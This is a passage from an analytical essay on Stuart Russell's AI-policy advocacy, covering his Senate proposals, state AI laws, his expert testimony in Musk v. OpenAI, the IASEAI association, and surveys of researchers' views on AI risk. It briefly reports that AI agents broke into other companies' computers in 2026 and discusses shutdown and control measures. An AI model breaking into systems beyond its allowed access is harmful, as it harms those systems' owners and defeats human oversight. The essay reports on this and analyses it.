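He admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. As a minimum, he wanted proof in advance that a system would never copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. In July he had mostly written about withdrawing a system after it misbehaved, a requirement that is much easier to meet.

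Tests alone can't guarantee that a chatbot won't cross a red line. If it goes through a million test conversations without crossing one, statisticians can be 95% confident that it crosses one in fewer than about three conversations per million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a day could still cross a red line about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that can fail badly, as it did when Russell's group won games against the Go programs.

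He also told the Senate that every copy of an open-source system should register itself with regulators and contain code that lets them shut it down.

### What became law

Blumenthal and Hawley took up the idea of licensing within two months. In September 2023 they published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced AI. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would require such developers to submit their systems for federal testing before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason. None of the three proposals has become law.

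In 2024 Russell supported SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. That August he signed a letter to California's leaders with Bengio, Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who all considered the bill the minimum needed for effective regulation. The bill did not require licences, so Russell was willing to accept much less than he had asked of the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models by size when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

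Three states have since passed laws based mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

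The table compares Russell's proposals with SB 1047, these three laws and the EU's AI Act. Congress has adopted none of the proposals listed.

| Russell's proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Not included | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Registration | Not included | Partly adopted (New York) | Partly adopted (largest models) |
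| Right to know one is dealing with a machine | Not included | Not adopted | Adopted |
| Proof of safety before release | Partly included | Not adopted | Partly adopted (high-risk uses) |
| Removal from the market | Partly included (by court order) | Not adopted | Partly adopted |
| A way to shut systems down | Included for copies the developer controls | Not adopted | Partly adopted (high-risk uses) |
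| A new agency | Partly included | Partly adopted (an office in New York) | Adopted |
| Checks in hardware | Not included | Not adopted | Not adopted |

The European law is closest to what Russell wanted. He told the Senate that he had given the early drafting team extensive analysis and advised members of the European Parliament, though many other people did too. The law lets regulators order a dangerous model off the market, but it has no red line that triggers this automatically. For high-risk uses such as hiring, developers mostly check their own compliance, and the EU has moved to postpone those rules until December 2027. California addresses the right to know in a separate law, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a user might take them for a person.

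Governments have partly met two of Russell's requests that the table omits because they depend on spending and diplomacy. They fund more safety research than in 2023, and public institutes in several countries compare methods for testing models, but no international body has power over developers.

The state laws may not last. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that President Trump's March 2026 plan would override state AI regulation. Musk's company SpaceXAI is challenging a California law in court, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warns that the challenge could overturn every state law on AI transparency.

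American law remains far from Russell's proposals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers, which he had named as a red line three years earlier, and no American law required OpenAI to withdraw anything. His proposed rule might not have applied either, because it would remove systems from the market and these agents were still in testing. A month earlier, he had called in a Guardian column for licences that would require developers to meet minimum safety standards both before building frontier systems and before releasing them, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026).

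Some company leaders now want more than disclosure too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety advocates had settled for transparency laws and export controls because nothing stronger seemed possible, and that these measures were not enough. Russell said in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of one AI company expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered this the best case because governments might otherwise not act at all.

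### Whether anyone could meet the standard

At the hearing, Russell raised a possible objection from developers, that nobody could give the proof he wants for a language model. He told the senators that companies might argue that the models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help, but that "this is no excuse". He does not think the public should have to accept a danger because its makers do not know how to remove it.

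That answers a company that wants sympathy, but it doesn't give a regulator a usable standard. Russell's nuclear example suggests one. Reactor designers show that an accident is extremely unlikely, not that it is impossible, and society decides how unlikely is enough. A law could set a maximum violation rate for each red line, with a much stricter limit for helping to make a pandemic virus than for defamation. Developers would still need to understand their models much better to show that they met the strictest limits, but companies and regulators would at least agree on what the evidence had to establish.

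In a January 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said that companies should have to prove their AI systems are safe and benefit people. He acknowledged that the standard was still missing and that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, which he thought was much easier for an aircraft.

Martin and Kelly (2026) take a more practical approach in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can limit how companies develop and release advanced AI, and that independent auditors can verify whether the companies comply. An auditor can check whether a company ran a required test or protected its computers, even if nobody can explain the model. But a company could follow every approved step and still produce a dangerous system, so this approach would not satisfy Russell's principle.

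### Whether licences protect large companies

Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. If meeting the rules costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half its revenue, so the large company might even welcome the rules.

Russell answered with a comparison to restaurants, which open by the thousand despite needing permits. I think this underestimates the problem. Restaurants can get permits cheaply because inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, but nobody knows what a provably safe language model looks like, and only the richest companies could afford to look for one. I see the same weakness in his joke that sandwiches have more regulations than AI, though it does show that detailed safety rules need not destroy an industry.

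The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the cost but leaves a gap if one of them builds something dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047. Blumenthal raised a different concern, telling the three witnesses that regulators often come to serve the industry they regulate. He proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly, and all three witnesses nodded.

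### Open models and locks in chips

Russell's proposals would be hardest on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Russell and the senators mostly called them "open source". In his December statement, Russell warned that publishing a model gives criminals access to it, and that users can easily remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. He cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign cost about $20 million and would now cost about $1,000.

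At the hearing, Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large open-source models, even though he had supported open source throughout his career. Amodei thought that the models released so far posed fairly limited risks and that small and medium ones should stay open. But he explained that a company can change a model on its own servers or cut off a user who abuses it, and that it loses both abilities once it publishes the model. On liability, Russell said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, nobody would excuse the company just because the label advised against keeping too much in one place.

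The uranium comparison is effective against a developer who refuses all responsibility, but it assumes that the product is about as dangerous as uranium. Most people who download a model use it for ordinary work. Outside researchers also need open models to study how language models work internally, and Russell himself considers ignorance of those workings the main obstacle to regulation.

Russell's demand for shutdown code in every copy would probably end open models. An open-weight model is essentially a file of numbers. Anyone who downloads it can run it with their own software and leave out the code that registers the copy or shuts it down on the regulator's order, so developers could comply only by not publishing the weights. SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring a shutdown mechanism only for copies under the developer's control, but that also meant it could not stop the copies that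 worry Russell most.

Ending open models would also concentrate control of the technology. In his opening statement, Hawley had described AI controlled by one, two or three corporations as "the true nightmare". Competition from free models is one of the few limits on those corporations' power. Russell did not address this drawback in either statement.

Russell's technical answer is the hardware check, so his proposal for open models depends on his proposal for chips. People can delete code from a file, but they can't easily alter a chip, and only a few companies can make advanced chips because the factories cost tens of billions of dollars. If chips ran only models with a valid signature, deleting the shutdown code would make a model useless.

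Russell returned to this in November 2026 in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his warning that open-weight models could, within a year, become as dangerous as handing out weapons to billions of people. His main concern was biological weapons. He said that nobody can contain the software once it is public, so manufacturers might have to build an unremovable security lock into chips.

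Locks on new chips could help with the models of the 2030s, but they would come too late for a danger that Russell expects within a year. Even if every new chip had a lock from tomorrow, the old ones would keep working. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the unlocked chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. That might be too little to train the largest new models, but it would be plenty to run models people had already downloaded.

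Governments would also have to decide who issues the signatures. The issuer could stop any program from running anywhere, a power that would appeal to dictators at least as much as to safety regulators. Russell recognized this problem in 2023 and said that programs carrying their own proofs would be better than a potentially restrictive licensing authority, but nobody can yet write such proofs for a language model.

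A lock would also need China's cooperation, because many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees with Russell that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Export controls can't recall a published model, but they can slow a country's access to advanced chips. Khawam thinks they can still reduce the danger if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

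### Predictions that have dated

Some of the technical claims in the July testimony soon became outdated. Russell wrote that language models could not add long numbers correctly despite seeing millions of examples. Current systems routinely add long numbers correctly, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

He also argued that a language model could not deliberate, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a word. The number of layers is still fixed for each word, but developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each word of the reasoning gets its own pass through the network, so a model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning does far more computation than one that answers at once. This training also weakened his claim that such systems have difficulty with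 complex plans. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, and agents now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Russell's view of scaling is harder to judge. He thought that adding data and computing power was unlikely to produce AGI "by itself", and that researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including systems with a consistent internal model of the world and ways to plan over long periods. Developers did change their methods as well as their scale, so his narrow claim about scaling alone has not been refuted. But they achieved long-term planning largely by training language models differently, without having to replace them. Amodei expects the existing trend to deliver extremely powerful AI if it continues for another year or two.

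Russell was also too dismissive of China. He told Blumenthal that people had slightly overstated the threat from Chinese laboratories, which he said mostly built inferior copies of American systems. American companies now use Chinese open-weight models in their own products.

In nearly all these mistakes, Russell underestimated how soon language models would become capable. This makes his case for regulation more urgent but gives less reason to trust his forecasts, including the one he made about open models in November 2026.

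### A paid expert in *Musk v. OpenAI*

On 4 May 2026 Russell testified in a federal court in Oakland in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, accused Altman and other leaders of breaking their promise to keep it a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. He wanted damages and Altman's removal from the board. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), Russell was the only expert Musk called to testify directly about AI technology.

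Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let Russell present his whole argument. She told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI and excluded talk of extinction. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo protested that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. The judge answered that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible".

 As NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports, she sided with OpenAI's lawyers on this point.

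The jury therefore heard mainly about less speculative harms. Russell listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, according to *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would gain a very big and growing advantage, and that this winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity. He described a tension between pursuing AGI and safety, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, a TechCrunch article reposted by AIChief.

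Russell's testimony helped Musk less than his lawyers presumably hoped. Russell was not there to assess OpenAI's corporate documents or internal safety policies, so he could explain why a race is dangerous but could not say whether OpenAI had broken a promise. His argument also applied to Musk, who was running a competitor. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), the judge made this point to Musk's lawyers before the jury came in and said many people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

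Reports of Russell's fee differ. The Associated Press reported $5,000 an hour, and The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* applied that rate to up to 40 hours of preparation. The Verge's live blog, as reposted in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, reported $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. The first 40 hours would therefore have cost Musk $200,000 or $160,000. The Verge's writer thought the testimony was an expensive way to use up time and could not see what it had to do with the dispute.

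American courts allow both sides to pay their experts, and Russell had been saying much the same in public since 2014, usually without a fee, so the payment is poor evidence that he changed his views to suit Musk. His choice of client is easier to criticise. He warned the court about companies racing to build AGI while testifying for the owner of one of them, which gave people who wanted to dismiss him as a partisan a reason to do so.

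Later that month the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had sacrificed safety to compete in the race that Russell described.

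## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

In 2024 Russell began building the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit that could argue his case without depending on him. He is its president. The association has individual members and affiliated organisations, and holds a yearly conference in Paris. It works on harms AI already causes, such as bias, and on the risk of losing control of AI.

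### Why Russell wanted a new body

The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 had raised hopes that governments would manage AI together. As those hopes faded, Russell became chair of a steering committee in May 2024 to create a global civil-society voice on AI, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later became an affiliate of the association. The founders incorporated the association in November 2024.

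Scientific societies such as the AAAI hold conferences and give prizes, but they seldom lobby for safety rules. AI companies lobby constantly, and in an online session in January 2026, Russell complained that they publicly ask for regulation while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate" the European AI Act, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the session. He said the companies have $20 trillion of capital behind them, but the association's views are much closer to those of most people. He wants the association to turn public worry about AI into political pressure.

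Researchers were also divided. Those who study bias and surveillance and those who study loss of control mostly had separate conferences, and some of them had clashed over the pause letter. Russell already regarded present and extreme harms as one problem, so he had a reason to want both groups in one association. The two groups also had a practical reason to work together, because both were asking the same governments for rules that the same companies often opposed.

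### Who runs it and who pays for it

Russell is interim president, and Mark Nitzberg, long CHAI's executive director, is interim executive director. They share a three-person board with Amir Banifatemi, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The association therefore still depends heavily on Russell and a close colleague. Its steering committee is much broader and includes Bengio, Tegmark, Andy Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Alondra Nelson and Kate Crawford, who both study AI's effects on society.

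The association refuses corporate gifts and runs entirely on volunteers, according to Stellar Moments. Its large donor, the Future of Life Institute, recommended a grant of $1.85 million for general support in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and another $1.95 million in a second notice (2026). The association is thus independent of AI companies' money but not of the institute, which organised the pause letter and whose co-founder Tegmark is on the steering committee. It also accepts company staff, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Francesca Rossi of IBM. They bring useful knowledge of how companies work but make it harder to present the association as outside the industry.

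Accounts of the association's size differ. CDAC Network puts the membership at more than 2,000. Stellar Moments gives 136 affiliates from over 100 countries, while Summify's summary *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)* gives over 120 affiliates in "dozens of countries". The two affiliate counts are close enough that they could both be right at different dates. The figure of over 100 countries is doubtful, because at least 64 of them would need to have exactly one affiliate each. It may refer to individual members. The affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and ICT4Peace, a Swiss group that has worked on autonomous weapons for years.

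### Paris, February 2025

The association held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Attendance was free, but the organisers invited people based on a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The OECD advertised a livestream, which probably explains why CDAC Network reports thousands of participants.

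Russell opened by describing two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI at all, and said that humanity was pursuing a third. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, by the market research firm Forrester, reports that he compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that has to stay up forever, with no safety standards in place.

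The programme of more than 40 talks covered both fields. Speaking remotely, Hinton argued that language models understand words much as people do. He expected them to surpass people because they can share trillions of bits at once, while people pass on knowledge in small pieces, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Anca Dragan described a technical path to misalignment. Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon proposed ranking several measures of fairness by priority, following the philosopher John Rawls.

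Evi Micha's talk belonged to both fields. To turn people's ratings of a chatbot's answers into a single scoring rule, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b* and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*).

If 60 of 100 people prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, the model fits a gap of about 0.4 between the scores, as if everyone had the same slight preference for short answers and sometimes chose differently by chance. Micha showed that the method fails basic principles of social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. This is a question of fairness, because some people's preferences lose out, and also a flaw in how developers specify an objective. Russell's proposal to keep a separate model of each person would avoid part of the problem.

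The conference ended with a ten-point call to action. The association asked for recognition of the significance of recent AI advances, measures to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, more publicly funded research, international cooperation, and binding safety standards. Governments could endorse most of these points without changing policy, but binding standards would require legislation.

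The mood was very different at the AI Action Summit, where governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Sundar Pichai of Google saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. The summit's statement, which CNW (2025) published, stressed the public interest and the need to close digital divides. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI.

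Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blamed governments for ignoring the experts. That describes the summit fairly, but the association had issued its call only three days earlier, when diplomats had presumably drafted most of their text. A participant from the Center for AI Policy, an American group that favoured regulation, argued in the group's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, when the debate needed to include those who doubted the case for regulation. Forrester noted that the businesses that buy AI were also missing, although they could demand safer products from their suppliers without waiting for a law.

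### The programme for 2026

By January 2026 the association's Council, which develops its policies, had reduced about 50 proposals to a short list. It had five policy priorities:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI systems
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- red lines, with proof before release that a system will not cross them
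- rules against AI systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

Russell had asked the Senate for versions of several of these in 2023. A newer idea is a professional rule against working on autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. Such a rule could strengthen the position of an engineer who wants to refuse the work. But programming a drone doesn't require membership in the association, so expelling a member would not stop the work.

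Russell also argued that AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause. He cited a Microsoft licence that limited the company's liability to $5. If companies had to pay in full, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures before covering them. He gave the example of early household electricity, which caused so many fires and electrocutions that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment.

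Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 10% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 billion, a twentieth as much. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Lawsuits therefore work much better when a chatbot harms a child than when a machine escapes control, which is a good reason for the association to want approval before release as well.

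Russell used Boeing's 737 Max 8 as his example in arguing for approval. According to Stellar Moments, he said that Boeing bypassed certification, and that two crashes then killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. The American regulator did certify the aircraft, but only after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. The example shows that weak oversight can be very expensive, and that certification can fail when inspectors rely on the company they are inspecting. AI regulators would depend on companies even more at first, because few people outside those companies have experience building the largest models.

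### Russian roulette in Delhi

In February 2026 Russell attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, part of the series that began at Bletchley. He told the news agency AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

A Russian roulette player with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying, close to the 20% probability of human extinction that Russell had used the month before as his example of an unacceptable risk. He suggested a limit of perhaps one in 100 million a year. Spread evenly over ten years, a 20% risk is about 2.2% a year, roughly two million times that limit.

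Russell accepts that nobody can calculate the real risk, so the 20% is only an opinion. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 2,000 times his limit. This is a good answer to people who think the usual estimates are exaggerated, but not to LeCun, who has no concerns about extinction at all.

Russell was harder on governments than on the companies. He believed the head of every main AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would dismiss its leader. Amodei's call for a slowdown seven months later fits this description fairly well, though it doesn't show that all of them want this. Russell said he had come to Delhi because it helps if each government understands the problem. He had a difficult audience, since India's government has chosen a largely deregulatory approach.

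Russell's work as president is hard to separate from what he would have done anyway. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he urged developers to give up the "arms race mentality". Jin (2025) introduced him as a Berkeley professor in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*. He did use the title of president when he signed a declaration on AI published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Nelson and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman also signed, as did Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on fairness and privacy.

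### Paris, February 2026

The association's second conference ran from 24 to 26 February at UNESCO House, the week after Russell's Delhi interview. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Hinton and Bengio spoke again. A news summary from The Gentle Light, *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, reports that the United States sent no meaningful delegation.

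The programme included human rights. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms with Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and a speaker from the human rights group WITNESS. Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, announced a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?".

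Researchers from the German AI research centre DFKI presented GRACE, a design for keeping AI agents within moral limits. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes its three parts. A moral module learns rules from a human instructor's feedback and determines which actions are allowed. A decision module picks the most effective of those actions, and a guardian checks that the agent complies. The researchers used an AI therapy assistant as their example. The instructor might teach the moral module that the assistant must call for help when a patient's life is in danger, even if it would otherwise keep the conversation private.

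The design resembles LeCun's guardrails more than Russell's own proposal, because the limits are separate from the agent's goal. People can read and correct explicit rules, which is an advantage over a black box. But like the guardrails, the rules cover only what somebody has thought of in advance.

Participants also discussed international red lines and monitoring AI systems as they run, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*. None of these accounts mentions a new list of demands like the ten points of 2025.

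### Whether ethics and safety researchers have joined forces

Margaret Mitchell's involvement is the best evidence that the association takes critics' concerns seriously. She criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, but she spoke at the association's first conference and now serves on its Council, even though the institute funds the association. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, serve on the same committee of the Council. Critics with established reputations would gain little from lending their names to a group that ignored their concerns. The association's policy priorities also reflect those concerns, since the right to know, privacy and the protection of children all address harms that AI can cause without being superhuman.

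The association has brought together people who already wanted stricter rules but disagreed about which harms to emphasise. The reconciliation is incomplete. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Margaret Mitchell, are not on the steering committee. Neither are LeCun, Ng or Melanie Mitchell, who doubt the danger of extinction. There is little sign that the association has started trying to persuade people who think stricter rules are unnecessary.

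Serving on the same committee is also easier than doing research together. Micha's talk and GRACE show that some work belongs to both fields, but the researchers might well have done it without the association. Two conferences are too few to show whether people who met there have started writing papers together or changing their minds.

### Whether any government has listened

No government is known to have adopted a rule because the association asked for it. The European Union passed a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves, but it did so before the association was incorporated. Governments have not agreed on red lines for AI.

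The association has access to international bodies. The OECD and UNESCO hosted its conferences, and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, was on the first programme. It is also seeking accreditation at the United Nations and UNESCO and a formal link with ISO, the body that sets international technical standards. The ISO link would let its experts comment on draft standards, although only national standards bodies would vote. This link may turn out to be the most useful, because regulators often rely on technical standards when a law is vague about what "safe" means.

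The association published its policy priorities less than a year ago, and the talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty, so the lack of results is weak evidence about whether the association will succeed. It is also too early to know whether it can become independent of its founder. As of mid-2026, Russell was still president and Nitzberg still interim director.

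## Evidence on whether researchers and the public were persuaded

Russell wanted to change what people believed about AI as well as what governments did. No known study isolates his effect on researchers or the public. Surveys show what people believe and, if repeated, whether beliefs have changed, but seldom why. Experiments can show that reading a text changes people's answers a few minutes later. Citations and testimony show that someone came across Russell's argument, but not that they would have thought differently without it.

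### The dispute of 2016

In March 2016, the AAAI sent its fellows a one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. The survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied (41%). Of those respondents, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

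Etzioni published the results that September in an article whose headline said that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups, and Inverse reported that 92.5% of the experts expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never arrive. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One fellow described Bostrom as "a professional scare monger" in a comment that BioEdge reprinted.

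Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted him as evidence that experts were not worried, although Russell had begun warning the public two years earlier. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the survey had not asked anyone whether superintelligence would be dangerous. They argued that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change, since its worst effects are decades away.

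Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey that did cover the danger. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is much closer to the point in dispute, but "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

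Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That also goes too far, because the form had no option for fellows who thought superintelligence possible but unlikely, and who might well have chosen "more than 25 years".

MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's reply below their article. He apologised for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that data should inform statements about risk, and said that time would tell who was right about the rest. Neither side disputed the survey numbers, but they disagreed about what followed from them. Etzioni took a distant date as a reason not to worry, while Russell thought the safety work might take as long as developing the technology. A survey about dates could not have settled that disagreement.

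### Asking researchers about Russell's own argument

AI Impacts, the research group that summarised Etzioni's survey, has asked AI researchers whether Russell's argument points at an important problem. Its questionnaire first quotes, under his name, a passage from his 2014 reply to Jaron Lanier, which ends with King Midas and the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The share of researchers who called the problem at least moderately important rose from two thirds in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) to 82% in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Between the two surveys, the share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI rose from about a third to 60%, and the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%.

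The group repeated the survey in October 2023 with a much larger sample (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, compared with 58% the year before. Support for more safety research was almost unchanged at 70%.

The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers had moved towards Russell's view before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and they moved no further in the year that followed. His book and the Reith Lectures came out during the six years of that earlier shift, so he may have persuaded some of them. But AI also improved quickly in that period, and other people were making similar arguments. The field grew too, so some of the change may come from newcomers rather than from people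 who changed their minds.

The question also measures only whether researchers agreed with the argument when they read it on the form. This is narrower than influence, because someone who had never heard of the argument before could still agree with it. Russell's name may have made respondents more likely to agree, since many had probably studied his textbook. Still, the survey's designers chose his paragraph to represent the case for AI risk, which is itself a small sign of influence.

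In 2022, 40% of the researchers surveyed thought the problem Russell describes was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only 27% thought it more valuable. Many apparently agreed with Russell that the danger was real but shared Andrew Ng's view that it was too early to work on it.

### What the estimates of extinction can bear

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but answers varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents said zero, while 48% said at least 10%. The share who said at least 10% fell to 38% in 2023, so researchers became, if anything, slightly less pessimistic during the year of the open letters.

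Small changes in wording change these answers a good deal. In 2022, one group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The groups were small, so random variation may explain the gap, but people also tend to find a specific story more likely than a general one.

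Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another team's research, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their 5% estimate is better evidence that they do not dismiss the danger than of how large it is.

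Low response rates are another weakness. The 2022 survey got replies from 17% of the people it contacted and the 2023 survey from 15%, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Most of the groups they checked responded at similar rates, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Critics remain unconvinced, and Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy, which also paid to set up CHAI, helped fund the research.

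A survey by University College London gave very different results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they think hides uncertainty and leaves out other ways of seeing the risks. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common.

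The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower response rate than the AI Impacts surveys. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The London team also split answers that match Russell's concern across several categories, including "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, so the headline figure of 3% understates support for his view, but even 8.4% is small. Far more researchers think Russell has identified an important problem than consider it the main thing to fear. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

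All these researchers answered before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Grace ran her survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as coming soon.

### An experiment with Russell's essay

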